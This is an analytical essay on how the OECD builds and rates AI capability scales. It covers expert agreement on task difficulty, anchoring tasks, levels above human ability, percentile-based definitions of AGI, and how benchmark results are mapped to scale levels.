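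The 45 statements in their experimental scale had an average Q of 1.67 piles. If the placements roughly follow a normal curve, individual judges' placements of a statement have a standard deviation of about 1.2 piles. With 300 judges, the standard error of a statement's median is about 0.09 piles, so another 300 judges of the same kind would put the statement in nearly the same place.

Judges of a different kind might not agree on the order. In *Judgmental Phenomena and Scales of Attitude Measurement* (1952), Carl Hovland and Muzafer Sherif had people sort statements about the social position of Black Americans, and found that judges with strong views crowded many statements into a few piles. Thurstone and Chave had discarded judges who put 30 or more statements into one pile because they assumed these judges were careless. That rule would have excluded many of Hovland and Sherif's judges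 who cared most about the subject, and the remaining judges would have agreed more closely.

The same choice arises with the shelf leaflet. Suppose expert 3 works on computer vision and ranks C hardest because a system would have to interpret the drawings. Removing this expert raises W from 0.70 to 0.89 without removing any task, and moves C below B in the combined order. Legendre describes how to identify such a judge by shuffling one judge's ranks at random many times and checking whether W falls. If W hardly changes, that judge was not contributing to the agreement. The test does not show whether the judge is ignorant or is the only person on the panel who knows the problem. Elliott's rule is to drop tasks rather than experts, which is safer for a multidisciplinary group.

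Patricia Cain Smith and Lorne Kendall (not the Kendall of Kendall's W) introduced concrete anchors for rating people at work in *Retranslation of Expectations* (1963). Their method produces what psychologists now call behaviourally anchored rating scales. Head nurses first named the qualities that matter in nursing and wrote examples of good, acceptable and poor behaviour for each. Other nurses then matched each example to a quality without seeing the original headings. Smith and Kendall discarded examples that this second group did not reliably match to the intended quality. Judges then rated how good or bad each remaining behaviour was, and Smith and Kendall also discarded examples whose ratings varied widely.

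Elliott's rule lacks the middle step, which Smith and Kendall called retranslation, and adding it would be useful. "Web crawl results", the misplaced anchor for language generation in the occupational study, would have failed this step. The shelf leaflet would probably fail too, since some experts would assign it to vision. A consistent ranking cannot reveal this fault, because experts might all agree that a task is hard while thinking of difficulties that have nothing to do with reading.

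Better anchors did not improve employee ratings much, however. In *Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales* (1975), Donald Schwab, Herbert Heneman and Thomas DeCotiis reviewed the research and found little evidence that these scales were more reliable than simpler ones or made raters less lenient. Raters still had to match the behavior they had observed to examples that it rarely resembled. People who place an AI system on a capability scale face the same problem when the system's results come from tasks unlike the anchors.

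The OECD's model was O*NET, a US occupational database that rates the level of each ability a job requires and illustrates the levels with tasks. For written comprehension, understanding highway signs is near the bottom, understanding an apartment lease is in the middle, and understanding a manual for repairing missile guidance systems is near the top. O*NET's ability scales derive from the work of the psychologist Edwin Fleishman, who had judges rate many candidate tasks and preferred those whose ratings varied little.

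A US National Research Council panel, in *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010), and the sociologist Michael Handel, in a 2016 review, both questioned whether raters can use the database's level scales as their designers intended. Few raters have seen a missile manual, for example, so they have to guess how hard it is. The manual is also hard largely because of its engineering content, while the lease is hard because of its legal wording, so a rater could reasonably doubt that the two belong on one scale. Even if judges agree closely that the manual is harder than the lease, the next user may not know where to put a job that requires reading insurance claims.

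### Can experts agree and still be wrong?

W measures how much the experts agree, not whether their ranking is correct. W for the flood report and the news report would be 1 if all four experts ranked the flood report lower, even if AI systems found it much harder. Experts who share a misconception therefore look reliable, and discussion can make this worse. Baret and colleagues list group polarisation, overconfidence and groupthink among the risks of having experts work towards a joint judgement. So rankings made before discussion are better evidence of agreement than rankings made after it, though discussion may improve the rankings by clarifying what the tasks involve.

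Educational testing offers the best evidence on how well experts judge difficulty, because test developers can compare the judgements with students' results. Experts have generally not judged it well. Isaac Bejar of the Educational Testing Service asked subject experts to predict the difficulty of questions on a test of written English. They did not come close to high accuracy even after long training, and they could not identify what made a question hard. *Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments* (Attali, Saldivia and colleagues, 2014) describes most earlier results as disappointing too. *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?* (Benton) calls a good way to estimate two tests' relative difficulty in advance "a holy grail in test development".

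This literature offers some support for Elliott's decision to ask for rankings. Attali and colleagues point out that the disappointing studies had judges rate each question separately, and argue that judges do better when they compare questions. Bejar also cites some evidence that raters can rank mathematics questions accurately. But comparisons take time. Twenty tasks make 190 pairs, and AIFS already had trouble finding experts willing to spend several hours on a test. Baret and colleagues considered giving each expert only some of the questions, but this needs a large sample of experts, and many questions require knowledge of several fields.

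One reasonable reply to the objection is that the group is multidisciplinary. If a roboticist, a linguist and a psychologist independently produce the same order, their agreement is less likely to come from a misconception peculiar to one field than if three linguists do. This only helps if all three understand the tasks. Baret and colleagues suggest that specialists in language processing may not know of advances in computer vision and may therefore underrate AI on questions with pictures. A panel with many language specialists and one vision specialist could agree closely and still be wrong about every task that involves a picture.

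The second reply is that an order of difficulty can be tested once systems attempt the tasks. If D is harder than B for AI, then systems should master B first, and a system that does D dependably should rarely fail at B. The occupational study of July 2022 contains a small example. Its experts thought that AI could already retrieve specific terminology, that writing concisely and in a way that suits the reader was moderately challenging, and that communicating with patients and presenting novel ideas were among the greatest hurdles. ChatGPT appeared four months later. According to Kalamova, experts said in follow-up meetings that it had closed the gap on some of the mid-level tasks, while novelty remained inconsistent. This matches the order the panel had implied, but the support is mild because the project's own experts made the judgements both before and after, and no one measured the systems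 on these tasks.

This check is not available for tasks that no system can attempt, so the panel's agreement is the only evidence for their order. Two tasks should not define different levels if competent experts cannot agree which is harder. Agreement supports the order, because the experts could have disagreed, but it does not rule out errors that they all share.

### Difficulty for people and difficulty for AI

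An anchor has to make sense to laypeople, but AI experts decide how hard it is. A reader who sees "reduce a 60-page report to one page" at level 3 will think of a person who can do this, and assume that person can also count the signatures on the last page. A machine that can summarize the report may not be able to count them. AI experts had already raised this concern about tests made for people.

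The rule partly answers the objection because laypeople only need to understand the tasks, while AI experts rank them. Elliott planned to translate the scales into human capabilities after the experts had settled the order. If a task that people find easy then appears at a high level, policy makers learn something useful, because an employer who knows that a robot struggles with a cluttered drawer will not plan to replace the person who tidies it.

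There is also no single human order for the scale to match. For example, a tax form is harder than a wiring diagram for an electrician but easier for an accountant. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) similarly criticises comparisons between AI and a human "average" because they mix up the difficulty of the problems with the choice of people who attempted them. Ordering the tasks by difficulty for AI avoids this confusion, but labelling a level "human" brings it back.

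But "difficulty for AI" may not be a single order either. Conventional software can find every mention of a surname in 10,000 pages but can't summarise a single page, while a language model can summarise the page but may miss some of the mentions. Two experts thinking of these different systems will rank the two tasks in opposite orders, and both will be right. The panel can avoid the dispute by agreeing on a type of system first, as AIFS learnt to do in its rating studies, but the resulting order is established only for that type. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* instead uses written rubrics to score what each task demands, without asking experts for a ranking.

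### What happens to the tasks that experts dispute?

If Elliott's premise is right, experts disagree mostly in areas of active research, so a rule that drops disputed tasks would remove the ones nearest the frontier. The scale would have plenty of anchors for things AI has done for years and things it may not do for decades, but few for the tasks it is just learning to do, which determine whether a rating should move this year. In the example, dropping C leaves nothing between answering a question about a news report and summarising 60 pages.

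However, the premise is about whether AI can do a task, while the rule only requires experts to agree on the order of tasks. An expert who has missed the latest results may wrongly deny that AI can do a task and still place it correctly between an easier and a harder one. The rule therefore excludes frontier tasks only to the extent that confusion about what AI can do affects how experts rank them. It may well affect them, since an expert who has just seen a system succeed at a task will tend to think of it as easier. No AIFS study measured how often this happens, because none asked for rankings.

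A panel should ask why its experts disagree about a task before discarding it, because disputes also have causes other than the frontier, and some of these are easy to fix. Four tasks split Kalamova's panel. Two of them were the manicure, which had only a short description, and the computer model of a part that nobody had specified, so the experts may have disagreed because they pictured different tasks. Similarly, expert 4 may have ranked the shelf leaflet easiest by assuming that the screw sizes are printed next to the drawings. The panel could specify that they are not, and move the task to a vision scale if it turns out to be mainly about drawings. These changes may resolve the dispute.

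Some tasks will remain in dispute after that. Elliott's design can partly fill the gap they leave, because benchmarks are also most plentiful in areas of active research, and these direct measures can show partial success between two anchors. The benchmark results still have to be matched to a described level, and without an anchor in that range, the description has to come from the tasks on either side. Publishing the disputed tasks and the experts' rankings alongside the anchors would take little effort. A ministry could then see that four experts placed the shelf leaflet anywhere from easiest to hardest, and a later panel could rank it again once systems had attempted it.

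## How can a scale describe levels that no AI system has reached?

The 2023 design calls for levels that are clearly beyond current techniques. Elliott wants the tasks at these levels to give non-experts concrete examples of today's limits and to mark important milestones for future development. If the scale stopped at the best current system, an official could not learn from it what AI still cannot do. It would also have no room for later improvement unless its builders added levels, and they would then be describing progress only after it had happened.

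In the example scale, the milestone at level 4 is weighing five conflicting reports on a bridge collapse. A transport ministry that employs people to do this can see that a level 3 rating doesn't cover their work. If the rating later rises to level 4, the ministry knows what has changed. It can also watch for this ability before researchers have built a benchmark of such reports.

Writing the milestone down early makes the standard harder to change afterwards. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks, a "constantly moving goalpost" because the criteria shift as AI masters tasks that once seemed to need human intellect. Someone could still decide later that the bridge reports were a poor test of comprehension, but they would have to argue against a published standard that experts set before they knew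 the result.

### Where the tasks come from

Existing benchmarks rarely cover the upper levels, so Elliott proposes two other sources of tasks. The project could take questions from tests made for people, particularly those such as PISA and PIAAC that already matter in policy discussions. It could also use tasks that illustrate current challenges for AI, which would help it follow a field before benchmarks exist for those challenges.

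Human tests let a scale's builders tie a level to the performance of a known group, but they may not cover the highest levels. On the Problem-solving scale that the OECD published in 2025, level 1 tasks resemble typical questions on standardised human tests, and level 3 tasks resemble the word problems. At level 4, the system has to identify which problems need solving in a complex social environment. Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen, who wrote the scale, point out that tests of problem solving often omit tacit knowledge and the interpretation of unstructured everyday situations. An exam question states the problem for the candidate, so even a very hard one doesn't test the ability to identify problems, which is what makes level 4 difficult.

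Experts can write challenge tasks to fill this gap, but they may call a task impossible for AI when nobody has seriously tried it. Elliott allows for the project to rate these tasks by asking experts, or by holding a competition or commissioning new AI systems and measuring how they do. The second method would help here, because if a well-funded team tries and fails, that is better evidence than a prediction that it would fail.

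Still, testers can learn little about the order of the tasks from failures. Suppose a system would complete one task once in 50 attempts and another once in 1,000. If testers try each task 20 times, the chance of seeing no successes is about 67% for the first task and 98% for the second, so the most likely result is no successes on either. The testers would learn that the system can't reliably complete either task, but experts would still have to judge which is harder.

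Some of the tasks that the OECD published for its upper levels would work better as anchors than others. Unloading a dishwasher, at level 4 for manipulation, is a good one because anyone can picture it and check whether a robot has done it. Writing an internationally bestselling autobiographical book, at level 5 for creativity, is a worse one because it takes years to test and sales also depend on marketing and luck. The top level for language requires a system to learn any language on the fly from small datasets, yet a typical task there is describing videos automatically. A system could do this in English without learning a new language, so a lay reader might credit it with far more than it can do.

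A level can be "beyond current techniques" even if some systems have shown parts of it. For the Vision scale, Robert Fisher, Anthony Cohn and Christopher Lochhead sampled 120 applications and placed three at level 4 and none at level 5. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* nevertheless rates vision at level 3, because performance at level 4 was not yet reliable enough.

### Average people or experts?

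Elliott wanted each scale to extend at least to the performance of human experts, and further where clear examples exist. The OECD's 2025 report defines level 5 as replicating all aspects of the corresponding human ability. These endpoints differ because a conference interpreter is an expert in language but may be unable to write a good joke, and an ordinary adult may be able to do a little of everything without being an expert in any of it.

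The level descriptors don't settle which people set the standard:

| Scale | Standard at level 5 |
|---|---|
| Vision | Human vision in general |
| Manipulation | A skilled person working under strict time limits |
| Problem solving | Complex problems that combine fields such as law, science and medicine |
| Creativity | World-class creators |
| Social interaction | "Unlimited" social memory and "flawless" adaptation to context |

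No person has unlimited memory, so even experts cannot meet the last of these standards. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* acknowledges that the scales vary between average and expert human performance. It lists clarifying these baselines as a next step, and leaves open whether to make them consistent or vary them deliberately.

There is a case for using different human standards on different scales. Most adults recognise a cup in poor light about equally well, so "human vision" is a fairly clear standard for everyday scenes. Creative ability differs much more between people, and an average would hide the difference between a competent writer and a great one. But the OECD also suggests that reaching level 5 on every scale could be a benchmark for human-level general intelligence, and no human would meet that benchmark with these descriptors.

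A wedding speech shows how much the choice of people matters. The OECD uses it as an example at level 4 for creativity, where AI matches the general population. Suppose guests read speeches without knowing who wrote them, and compare one by an AI system with speeches by three groups of 100 people. The numbers are made up:

| Human reference group | People whose speech the guests like less than the system's | Verdict on the system |
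|---|---|---|
| Adults chosen at random | 75 | Better than most people |
| Adults who have given a wedding speech before | 50 | Average |
| Professional speechwriters | 5 | Far below expert level |

The system and its speech are the same in every row, yet a journalist could truthfully report either that AI has passed human level at writing speeches or that it is nowhere near it. A rating can serve different readers only if it names the group of people the system is compared with. The first row matters to a best man who would otherwise write the speech himself, and the last matters to an agency deciding whether it still needs its writers.

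Researchers also have not agreed on which group of people to compare AI with. *A Definition of AGI* uses a "well-educated adult". *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* proposes the whole world population, but acknowledges that AI may match this group more easily than it would match a healthy, educated sample.

### What comes after human level?

The OECD distinguishes two kinds of superhuman performance. AI is quantitatively superhuman when it does something people also do, but faster, more accurately or with more data, and qualitatively superhuman when it does something people cannot do. The current scales stop at human ability, but the OECD may extend them to cover qualitatively superhuman performance.

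Quantitatively superhuman performance, such as searching 10,000 pages for a surname, is common at the bottom of the scales. The OECD also describes symbolic AI systems, which work with explicit rules, as superhuman in narrow areas such as logistics planning, but places them at level 2 for problem solving. An AI system can be superhuman at an easy task and useless at a harder one, so "superhuman" is not a level above "expert".

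*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of AI capabilities not found in people: perception by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and generating images directly. Some capabilities are harder to classify. A system that compares 100 million pages does something no individual can do, because nobody could read that many in a lifetime. By the OECD's definition this is still only quantitatively superhuman, because people can read and compare pages. But for a ministry that wants to find contradictions across its whole archive, the system makes a new kind of work possible.

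Anchors above expert level are also harder to check. Beating the world champion shows that a chess program is better, so chess provides the kind of clear example that Elliott asked for. In mathematics, people may be able to check a proof that none of them could have found. Neither kind of check works for the bridge reports. If every engineer thought a system's explanation of the collapse was wrong, they could not easily tell whether the system had surpassed them or made a mistake. A level beyond experts is therefore practical only for tasks where people can verify a success they could not achieve themselves.

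### Levels defined by percentiles

A different approach avoids having to predict which tasks will be hard. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, define levels of AGI by the share of people that a system outperforms. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the levels of performance as follows, apart from the name of level 4, which was originally "Virtuoso":

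| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | No AI involved |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of people |

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses the new name and the same thresholds. "Skilled" means having the skill in question, so Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. They rate generality separately from performance, and a general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 they classed the leading language models as "Emerging AGI" because they judged the models Competent at some tasks, such as writing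 short essays, but only Emerging at most tasks.

Experts don't need to rank the upper levels, because a system that outperforms 99% of a group must also outperform 90% of it, whatever the task and whatever techniques AI uses in future. The thresholds are also the same for every skill, whereas level 5 on the OECD's scales can mean ordinary eyesight or world-class creativity. But a percentile does not describe what a system can do. The transport ministry can't tell from "better than 90% of skilled readers" whether the system can weigh the bridge reports, because that depends on whether readers at that level can.

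The OECD objects that definitions of this kind, such as outperforming 100% of humans, are abstract and hard to measure in practice. Morris and colleagues largely accept that the measurement is missing, since they write that classifying systems unambiguously will require a standardised benchmark of tasks. The objection is therefore fair to the 2023 framework, but it may not always hold.

Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose a way to make the measurements. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as attention, memory and reasoning, and would test an AI system on each with several kinds of task that developers have not seen. A large sample of people would take the same tests with the same instructions and tools. Testers could then calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty.

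This would make the middle levels measurable. With a random sample of 400 people, the margin of error around the 50th percentile is about plus or minus five percentage points. The top level, "100% of humans", is harder to measure. Suppose a system outperforms all 300 people in a random sample. If 1% of the population were better than the system, the chance of missing them all would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. That is reasonable evidence that no more than 1% of people are better, but 1% of the world's adults is tens of millions. Burnell and colleagues accept that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to quantify, and that even a representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability. The OECD's objection therefore holds for the top level, except in fields like chess where the best people are known and will compete.

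The choice of people to compare AI systems against is also a problem. Burnell and colleagues would use a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, while Morris and colleagues use people who have the skill. Very few adults can interpret for a court, so a poor machine interpreter might outperform 99% of a representative sample but fail to reach the 50th percentile of people who do the job. The difference should be smaller for broad faculties such as memory, which everyone uses.

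The OECD's own upper levels are open to the same objection. The OECD reports that experts estimated these levels even where they lacked solid measures of performance. Describing a level in words makes it easier to understand but doesn't make it easier to test. The OECD would ideally support each scale with formal tests that give comparable results for AI and people, but many areas have no such tests. It names social interaction and creativity as examples, and Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

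A scale could combine the two approaches. An anchoring task would define what the system has to do, and a percentile of a named group would set how well it has to do it. Level 4 of the example scale could require a system to explain the bridge collapse at least as well as the median of 100 qualified structural engineers. A lay reader can understand this requirement, and a team with enough money could test it.

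### Where does the cure for hallucination belong?

Percentiles do not help to order problems that nobody has solved. The OECD's treatment of hallucination shows how difficult ordering them can be. Its knowledge scale places the solution to hallucination at level 5, while its metacognition scale places critical evaluation at level 3. Its Language scale places critical thinking, which would let a system catch its own false statements, at level 5. The OECD attributes the difference to differing views on how hard the problem will be to fix, and adds that future versions may need to harmonise the scales.

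Level numbers are not comparable across scales, so the conflict is over which abilities must come first. At level 4 of the knowledge scale, a system learns step by step through interaction with the world. A system must master each level before the next, so the scale implies that AI will learn this way before it stops hallucinating. Level 3 of the metacognition scale does not require this kind of learning.

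Suppose developers build a language model that checks every claim and almost never invents anything, but learns nothing after its training. The checking could help it reach level 3 for metacognition. On the knowledge scale it would stay at level 3, where the OECD already placed the best systems in November 2024, even though it had almost eliminated one of AI's best-known faults.

Systems aren't expected to overcome hallucination until level 5, but it already counts against them at level 3. The OECD gives it as one reason why language models only just reach level 3 for language, and as the reason why they are too brittle for level 3 in problem solving.

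Part of the explanation may be that "fixing hallucination" is a matter of degree. If a system invents 1% of its claims, independently of one another, it usually answers a single question truthfully. But a report with 100 claims has only about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no inventions. To produce a clean report nine times out of ten, the system could invent only about one claim in 1,000. One expert might call the problem solved at an error rate of 1%, while another might wait until it fell to 0.1%.

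Experts may also imagine different solutions to an unsolved problem. Those who expect developers to fix hallucination by having a system look up each claim in a reliable source may consider it a modest engineering problem, while those who think a system must first know the limits of its own knowledge will rank it much higher. The numeracy panel split in a similar way when its members imagined different systems. Experts cannot avoid such a split over an unsolved problem by describing the system first, because nobody yet knows which solution will work.

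This case is a reason to anchor the upper levels with tasks rather than with the names of AI's faults. It isn't evidence that a panel of experts would fail to agree, since different authors wrote the three scales. "Summarise the flood report in 100 claims without inventing any, in at least nine attempts out of ten" sets a standard without specifying how a system must meet it. Experts could rank this task against one that requires a system to keep learning, such as running an unfamiliar household for a month. If they couldn't agree on the order, putting both tasks at the same level would avoid a false claim about which comes first. But a system that mastered only one would then get no credit for it, so it would be better to report the two abilities separately until AI has mastered one of them.

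## How are benchmark results placed on a scale, and who checks the placement?

Elliott leaves it to small specialist teams and their peer reviewers to decide which level of a scale AI has reached, but he only outlines how benchmark results should be mapped to levels. He says the team should develop "some way of indicating" partial and full performance within the range that current benchmarks cover. He gives no pass mark and no formula for combining several benchmarks.

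### A mapping step by step

This example uses the written comprehension scale from the first section and made-up benchmark results. The scale's four levels run from finding a word in a medicine leaflet to weighing five conflicting reports on a bridge collapse.

The team first marks the levels where it can't expect any current benchmark. Level 1 is so easy for software that nobody publishes results on it any more, and level 4 is so hard that nobody has tried to build a test for it, which leaves levels 2 and 3. A benchmark can also be missing because researchers never took an interest, as with numeracy questions before 2021, so the team should write down why it thinks each gap exists.

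Next, the team selects direct measures for the range in between, looking for tasks that resemble the anchoring tasks and that developers have not seen. Suppose it picks 1,000 questions about news reports for level 2 and 500 reports to summarise for level 3. The best system answers 96% of the questions correctly and keeps all the original's qualifications in 355 of the 500 summaries (71%).

The third step is to judge where this performance is full and where it is partial. An average of 71% could mean that the system is moderately good at every kind of report, or that it is excellent at some and poor at others. The team therefore divides the results:

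| Kind of report | Number tested | Summaries that keep every qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 pages | 200 | 190 (95%) |
| 21 to 80 pages | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Scanned pages with tables | 100 | 45 (45%) |

The anchor for level 3 is a 60-page flood report, so the second row matters most. The system loses at least one qualification in two out of five long reports. It performs fully at level 2 and partially at level 3, and the team rates it at level 2 with a note that it can already summarise short reports. A team that looked only at the average, or that considered 60% good enough, might have chosen level 3. A team should therefore decide what counts as reliable before it sees the results.

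Finally, the team sends the mapping to other specialists in language processing, who can ask whether the team overlooked a better benchmark and whether the chosen ones measure what the level descriptor describes. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed how much the second question matters. They took passages from SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short texts, and added a sentence that resembled the question but did not change the answer. The average score of 16 published systems fell from 75% to 36%. A team that relied on the original scores might have put these systems at level 2 of the comprehension scale, although many of them were apparently still matching words, as at level 1.

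### How the evidence changes over time

The evidence for each level passes through the three phases that Elliott described: expert judgement, then direct measures, then expert judgement again. At any given time, different levels of the same scale are in different phases. On the 2025 scales, the OECD describes the bottom levels as solved problems, says standard benchmarks often exist for the middle levels, and relies on experts' estimates for higher levels that lack solid measures.

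A rating can easily go wrong during the change from one phase to the next. Researchers starting on a hard task usually build a benchmark for a simpler version of it. The first benchmark for the bridge reports might contain two one-page reports that disagree about a single fact. A system could soon score 90% on it without being able to do what level 4 describes, and a team that had waited years for any direct measure at this level might give the score too much weight.

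At the other end, researchers stop testing a task because they consider it solved, and experts then assume that newer systems can still do it. They may be wrong. For example, a language model might miss some mentions of a surname that older software would find. The rating can stay the same because it covers the best AI available, which includes the old software. But a ministry that buys only the language model may lose an ability it took for granted.

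The OECD counts experts' second-hand evaluation of test results as an indirect measure. So even in the middle phase, a level that a team derives from benchmark results is an indirect measure, however objective the results are.

### Three studies of existing tests

AIFS originally expected experts to draw on benchmark results when they rated AI, but did not plan to build its indicators from those results. Elliott attributes the change both to the experts' doubts about tests made for people and to their repeated references to direct measures when they described what AI could do. The experts often knew the flaws that researchers were trying to fix in those measures. In 2021 the project held two meetings on direct measures and commissioned work on how to select and organise them, which led to three studies.

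The computer scientists Anthony Cohn and José Hernández-Orallo worked on selecting tests. They developed a framework for describing "evaluation instruments", their term for benchmarks, competitions and other tests of AI, and tried it on 36 of them. Raters choose a value for each facet, or feature, of a test. Realism, for example, runs from toy problems to real-life situations. The facets are grouped under validity, consistency and fairness in the figures in the OECD's 2023 volume. These groups correspond to the qualities the OECD wants in its own measures, which should reflect the capability they claim to measure, give consistent information and treat different AI systems equally.

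The study also compared the raters' choices to measure how far they agreed on each facet. If raters can't agree on whether a benchmark's tasks are realistic, two mapping teams that both look for realistic benchmarks will choose different ones. However, the percentage of matching choices can make a facet look more reliable than it is when almost all benchmarks are alike on that facet. Suppose two raters each choose "fixed tasks" for 90% of the benchmarks and "changing tasks" for the rest. If they chose at random at these rates, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Agreement of 85% is therefore only three points better than chance, out of a possible 18. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 3/18, or about 0.17, which is low.

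A description of this kind helps a team choose its evidence, but the team still has to compare the tasks with the anchors to assign a level. Two benchmarks could have the same values on every facet even if one requires finding a word in a leaflet and the other requires summarizing a long report.

A second study applied the facets to eight evaluation campaigns run by two public bodies, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and France's national metrology and testing laboratory (LNE). In a campaign, an organisation tests several systems under the same rules. In its face recognition tests, NIST runs developers' software on private photographs, so developers can't train on them or report only their best results. Such campaigns are therefore strong evidence for a mapping, but they usually cover one application. A very low error rate in matching passport photographs is little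 evidence that software can follow what several people are doing in a crowded kitchen, and the Vision scale has to cover both.

In the third study, Yvette Graham, a specialist in language processing, examined how AI's results on language benchmarks could be combined and compared with human competence. Many benchmarks have no close human equivalent. Syntactic parsing, for example, was long a standard test for AI. People parse sentences constantly without noticing, but employers don't ask job applicants to diagram them. A high parsing score shows that AI has progressed, but not which human tasks it can now do.

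Elliott concluded from these studies that many direct measures follow rigorous protocols, but that it is difficult to combine them into indicators that stay valid over time or to use them to compare AI with people. His design therefore relies on teams of specialists. If the benchmarks had been uniform and had all included human results, a statistical office could have combined them by formula, as it does with prices.

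### How specialists mapped language, vision and knowledge

Graham later wrote the OECD's Language scale with Arthur Graesser and Swen Ribeiro. Language has thousands of tests, so they started from the roughly 40 types of task that researchers use to organise the field, such as translation, question answering and dialogue. They sampled half of these types and looked at one or more major benchmarks or "shared tasks" for each. Researchers develop shared tasks jointly to compare their systems. According to the OECD, current performance on a type of task often matches one of the scale's levels, but that level may change when researchers make the shared task harder.

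One weakness of using types of task as examples is that tasks of the same type can differ widely in difficulty. "Summarisation" includes both shortening a paragraph and reducing a 60-page report, so it has no fixed place in an order of difficulty. The scale gives dialogue as a typical task at level 4, although chatbots at level 3 routinely hold dialogues. An anchoring task in Elliott's sense would specify a particular dialogue, such as settling a dispute between two neighbours over several meetings, and would stay the same as the field advanced.

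For the Vision scale, Fisher, Cohn and Lochhead used applications instead of benchmarks. They sampled 120 from a database of more than 600, favouring applications that did their task fairly robustly. Half performed at level 2, and a substantial number at levels 1 and 3. A rating describes the best reliable AI, so the half at level 2 did not lower the Vision rating. The researchers chose level 3 because they found robust performance there and only three applications above it.

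A sample can miss the best system. If exactly one of 600 applications had reached level 5, a random sample of 120 would have missed it 80% of the time. Specialists in computer vision would probably have heard of such a system, and their knowledge makes up for much of this weakness. It therefore supports the claim that no system has reached level 5 more than the sample does.

The authors also collected judgements on 32 component abilities, such as detecting objects and analysing motion, from their own review of the literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT. The OECD describes the results for applications and for components as "converging evidence" for level 3. The two sets of results are partly independent, because an application has to work in practice while a judgement about a component can rest on published papers. ChatGPT's agreement with the literature review is weak confirmation,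 because it was probably trained on much of the same literature.

Christian Lebiere, who wrote the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, instead related AI systems to its levels by analysing what their design allows them to store, retrieve and learn. A model that stops learning when its training ends can't reach level 4, however well it does on tests. This method doesn't need benchmarks and can rule out a level with some confidence. It is less useful for showing that a system has reached a level, since a design may allow a kind of learning that works poorly in practice. Lebiere also proposed quantitative measures that researchers could develop to supplement the method.

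### Does a level require most aspects or all of them?

Level descriptors usually cover several aspects of an ability, and systems often have only some of them. The OECD gives two rules for such cases. In its overview of the ratings, the OECD requires a system to have "most aspects" of a level, consistently and reliably, but in its chapter on method, it writes that AI with a given rating can simulate "all aspects" of the capability up to that level.

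These rules can give different results. For example, a system might reach levels 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1 on a scale's six dimensions. The "most aspects" rule would rate it 3, because it reaches at least level 3 on four of them. The "all aspects" rule would rate it 1, the level of its weakest dimension.

For language, the choice of rule decided the rating. The OECD's experts placed the leading language models of November 2024 at the threshold between levels 2 and 3, and the OECD set the rating at 3 because the models had most of what level 3 describes. The scale's authors distinguish six dimensions of language ability:

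| Dimension | What level 3 requires | The OECD's assessment of leading language models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Reliably interprets and produces correct meanings | Hallucinate, and have trouble with subtle nuances |
| Modality | Handles most forms, such as text and speech | Have trouble with physical forms of communication |
| Languages | Supports a variety of languages | Excel |
| Knowledge | Draws on several collections of text | Excel |
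| Reasoning | Some problem solving, logic and social reasoning | Cannot reason analytically in a well-formed way |
| Learning | Improves through further training by developers | Excel at this, but do not learn dynamically |

On a plain reading of this table, the models meet the requirements for modality, languages, knowledge and learning, but not for meaning or reasoning. That is four of the six, which counts as "most" but not "all", so the second rule would give a rating of 2.

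The OECD says the models fall short of level 3 partly because they can't learn dynamically. But the full descriptor of level 3 requires only further training by developers, and continuous learning first appears at level 4. The reasoning requirement also differs between versions of the descriptor. The full version requires "some forms" of logic and social reasoning, which a sympathetic expert might say the models already had. The OECD's summary table describes level 3 systems as having "advanced" logical and social reasoning. An official who reads only the table would credit AI with an ability that it lacks, according to the commentary below the table.

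The OECD adds that a particular system may lack some aspects because of its design, and that ratings describe the general state of the art. The two rules could therefore be reconciled by applying "all aspects" to AI as a whole and "most aspects" to a single system. The rating for social interaction fits this reading well. The language model GPT-4o has a strong social memory but no body and no sense of identity, while Sony's robot dog AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is worse at solving social problems. Both are rated 2, and together they cover more of level 2 than either does alone.

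This doesn't help for language, because the OECD names no other system that makes up for what the models lack. Siri, its example of a less general system, is weaker in both knowledge and reasoning. Even where systems complement one another, the combination may not exist as a product. The OECD acknowledges that developers may find it hard to integrate narrow capabilities into one general system. An employer who reads "level 2 for social interaction" would reasonably expect to buy a single machine that does what level 2 describes.

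The OECD has also been stricter with other borderline cases. It reports that models such as GPT-4 generally performed at "levels 2-3" on the scale for metacognition and critical thinking, but it gives a rating of 2, explaining that the models had trouble with unfamiliar information and with evaluating their own knowledge, both of which level 3 requires. In problem solving, language models can handle problems in everyday language, a level 3 skill, but only the kinds of problem found at level 1, and the OECD puts them at level 1. The experts may have had good reasons for each decision, but a reader who compares a 3 for language with a 2 for metacognition can't tell how much of the difference comes from AI's abilities and how much from the rule used to assign the ratings.

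The difference can affect policy. In its article for a general audience, the OECD rates language models at 3 for language without mentioning the threshold. The choice may also affect the OECD's measure of how exposed occupations are to AI, and a single borderline decision could make many jobs look more exposed. If a clerical job requires language at level 3, a rating of 3 means AI meets the requirement, while a rating of 2 leaves a gap of one level.

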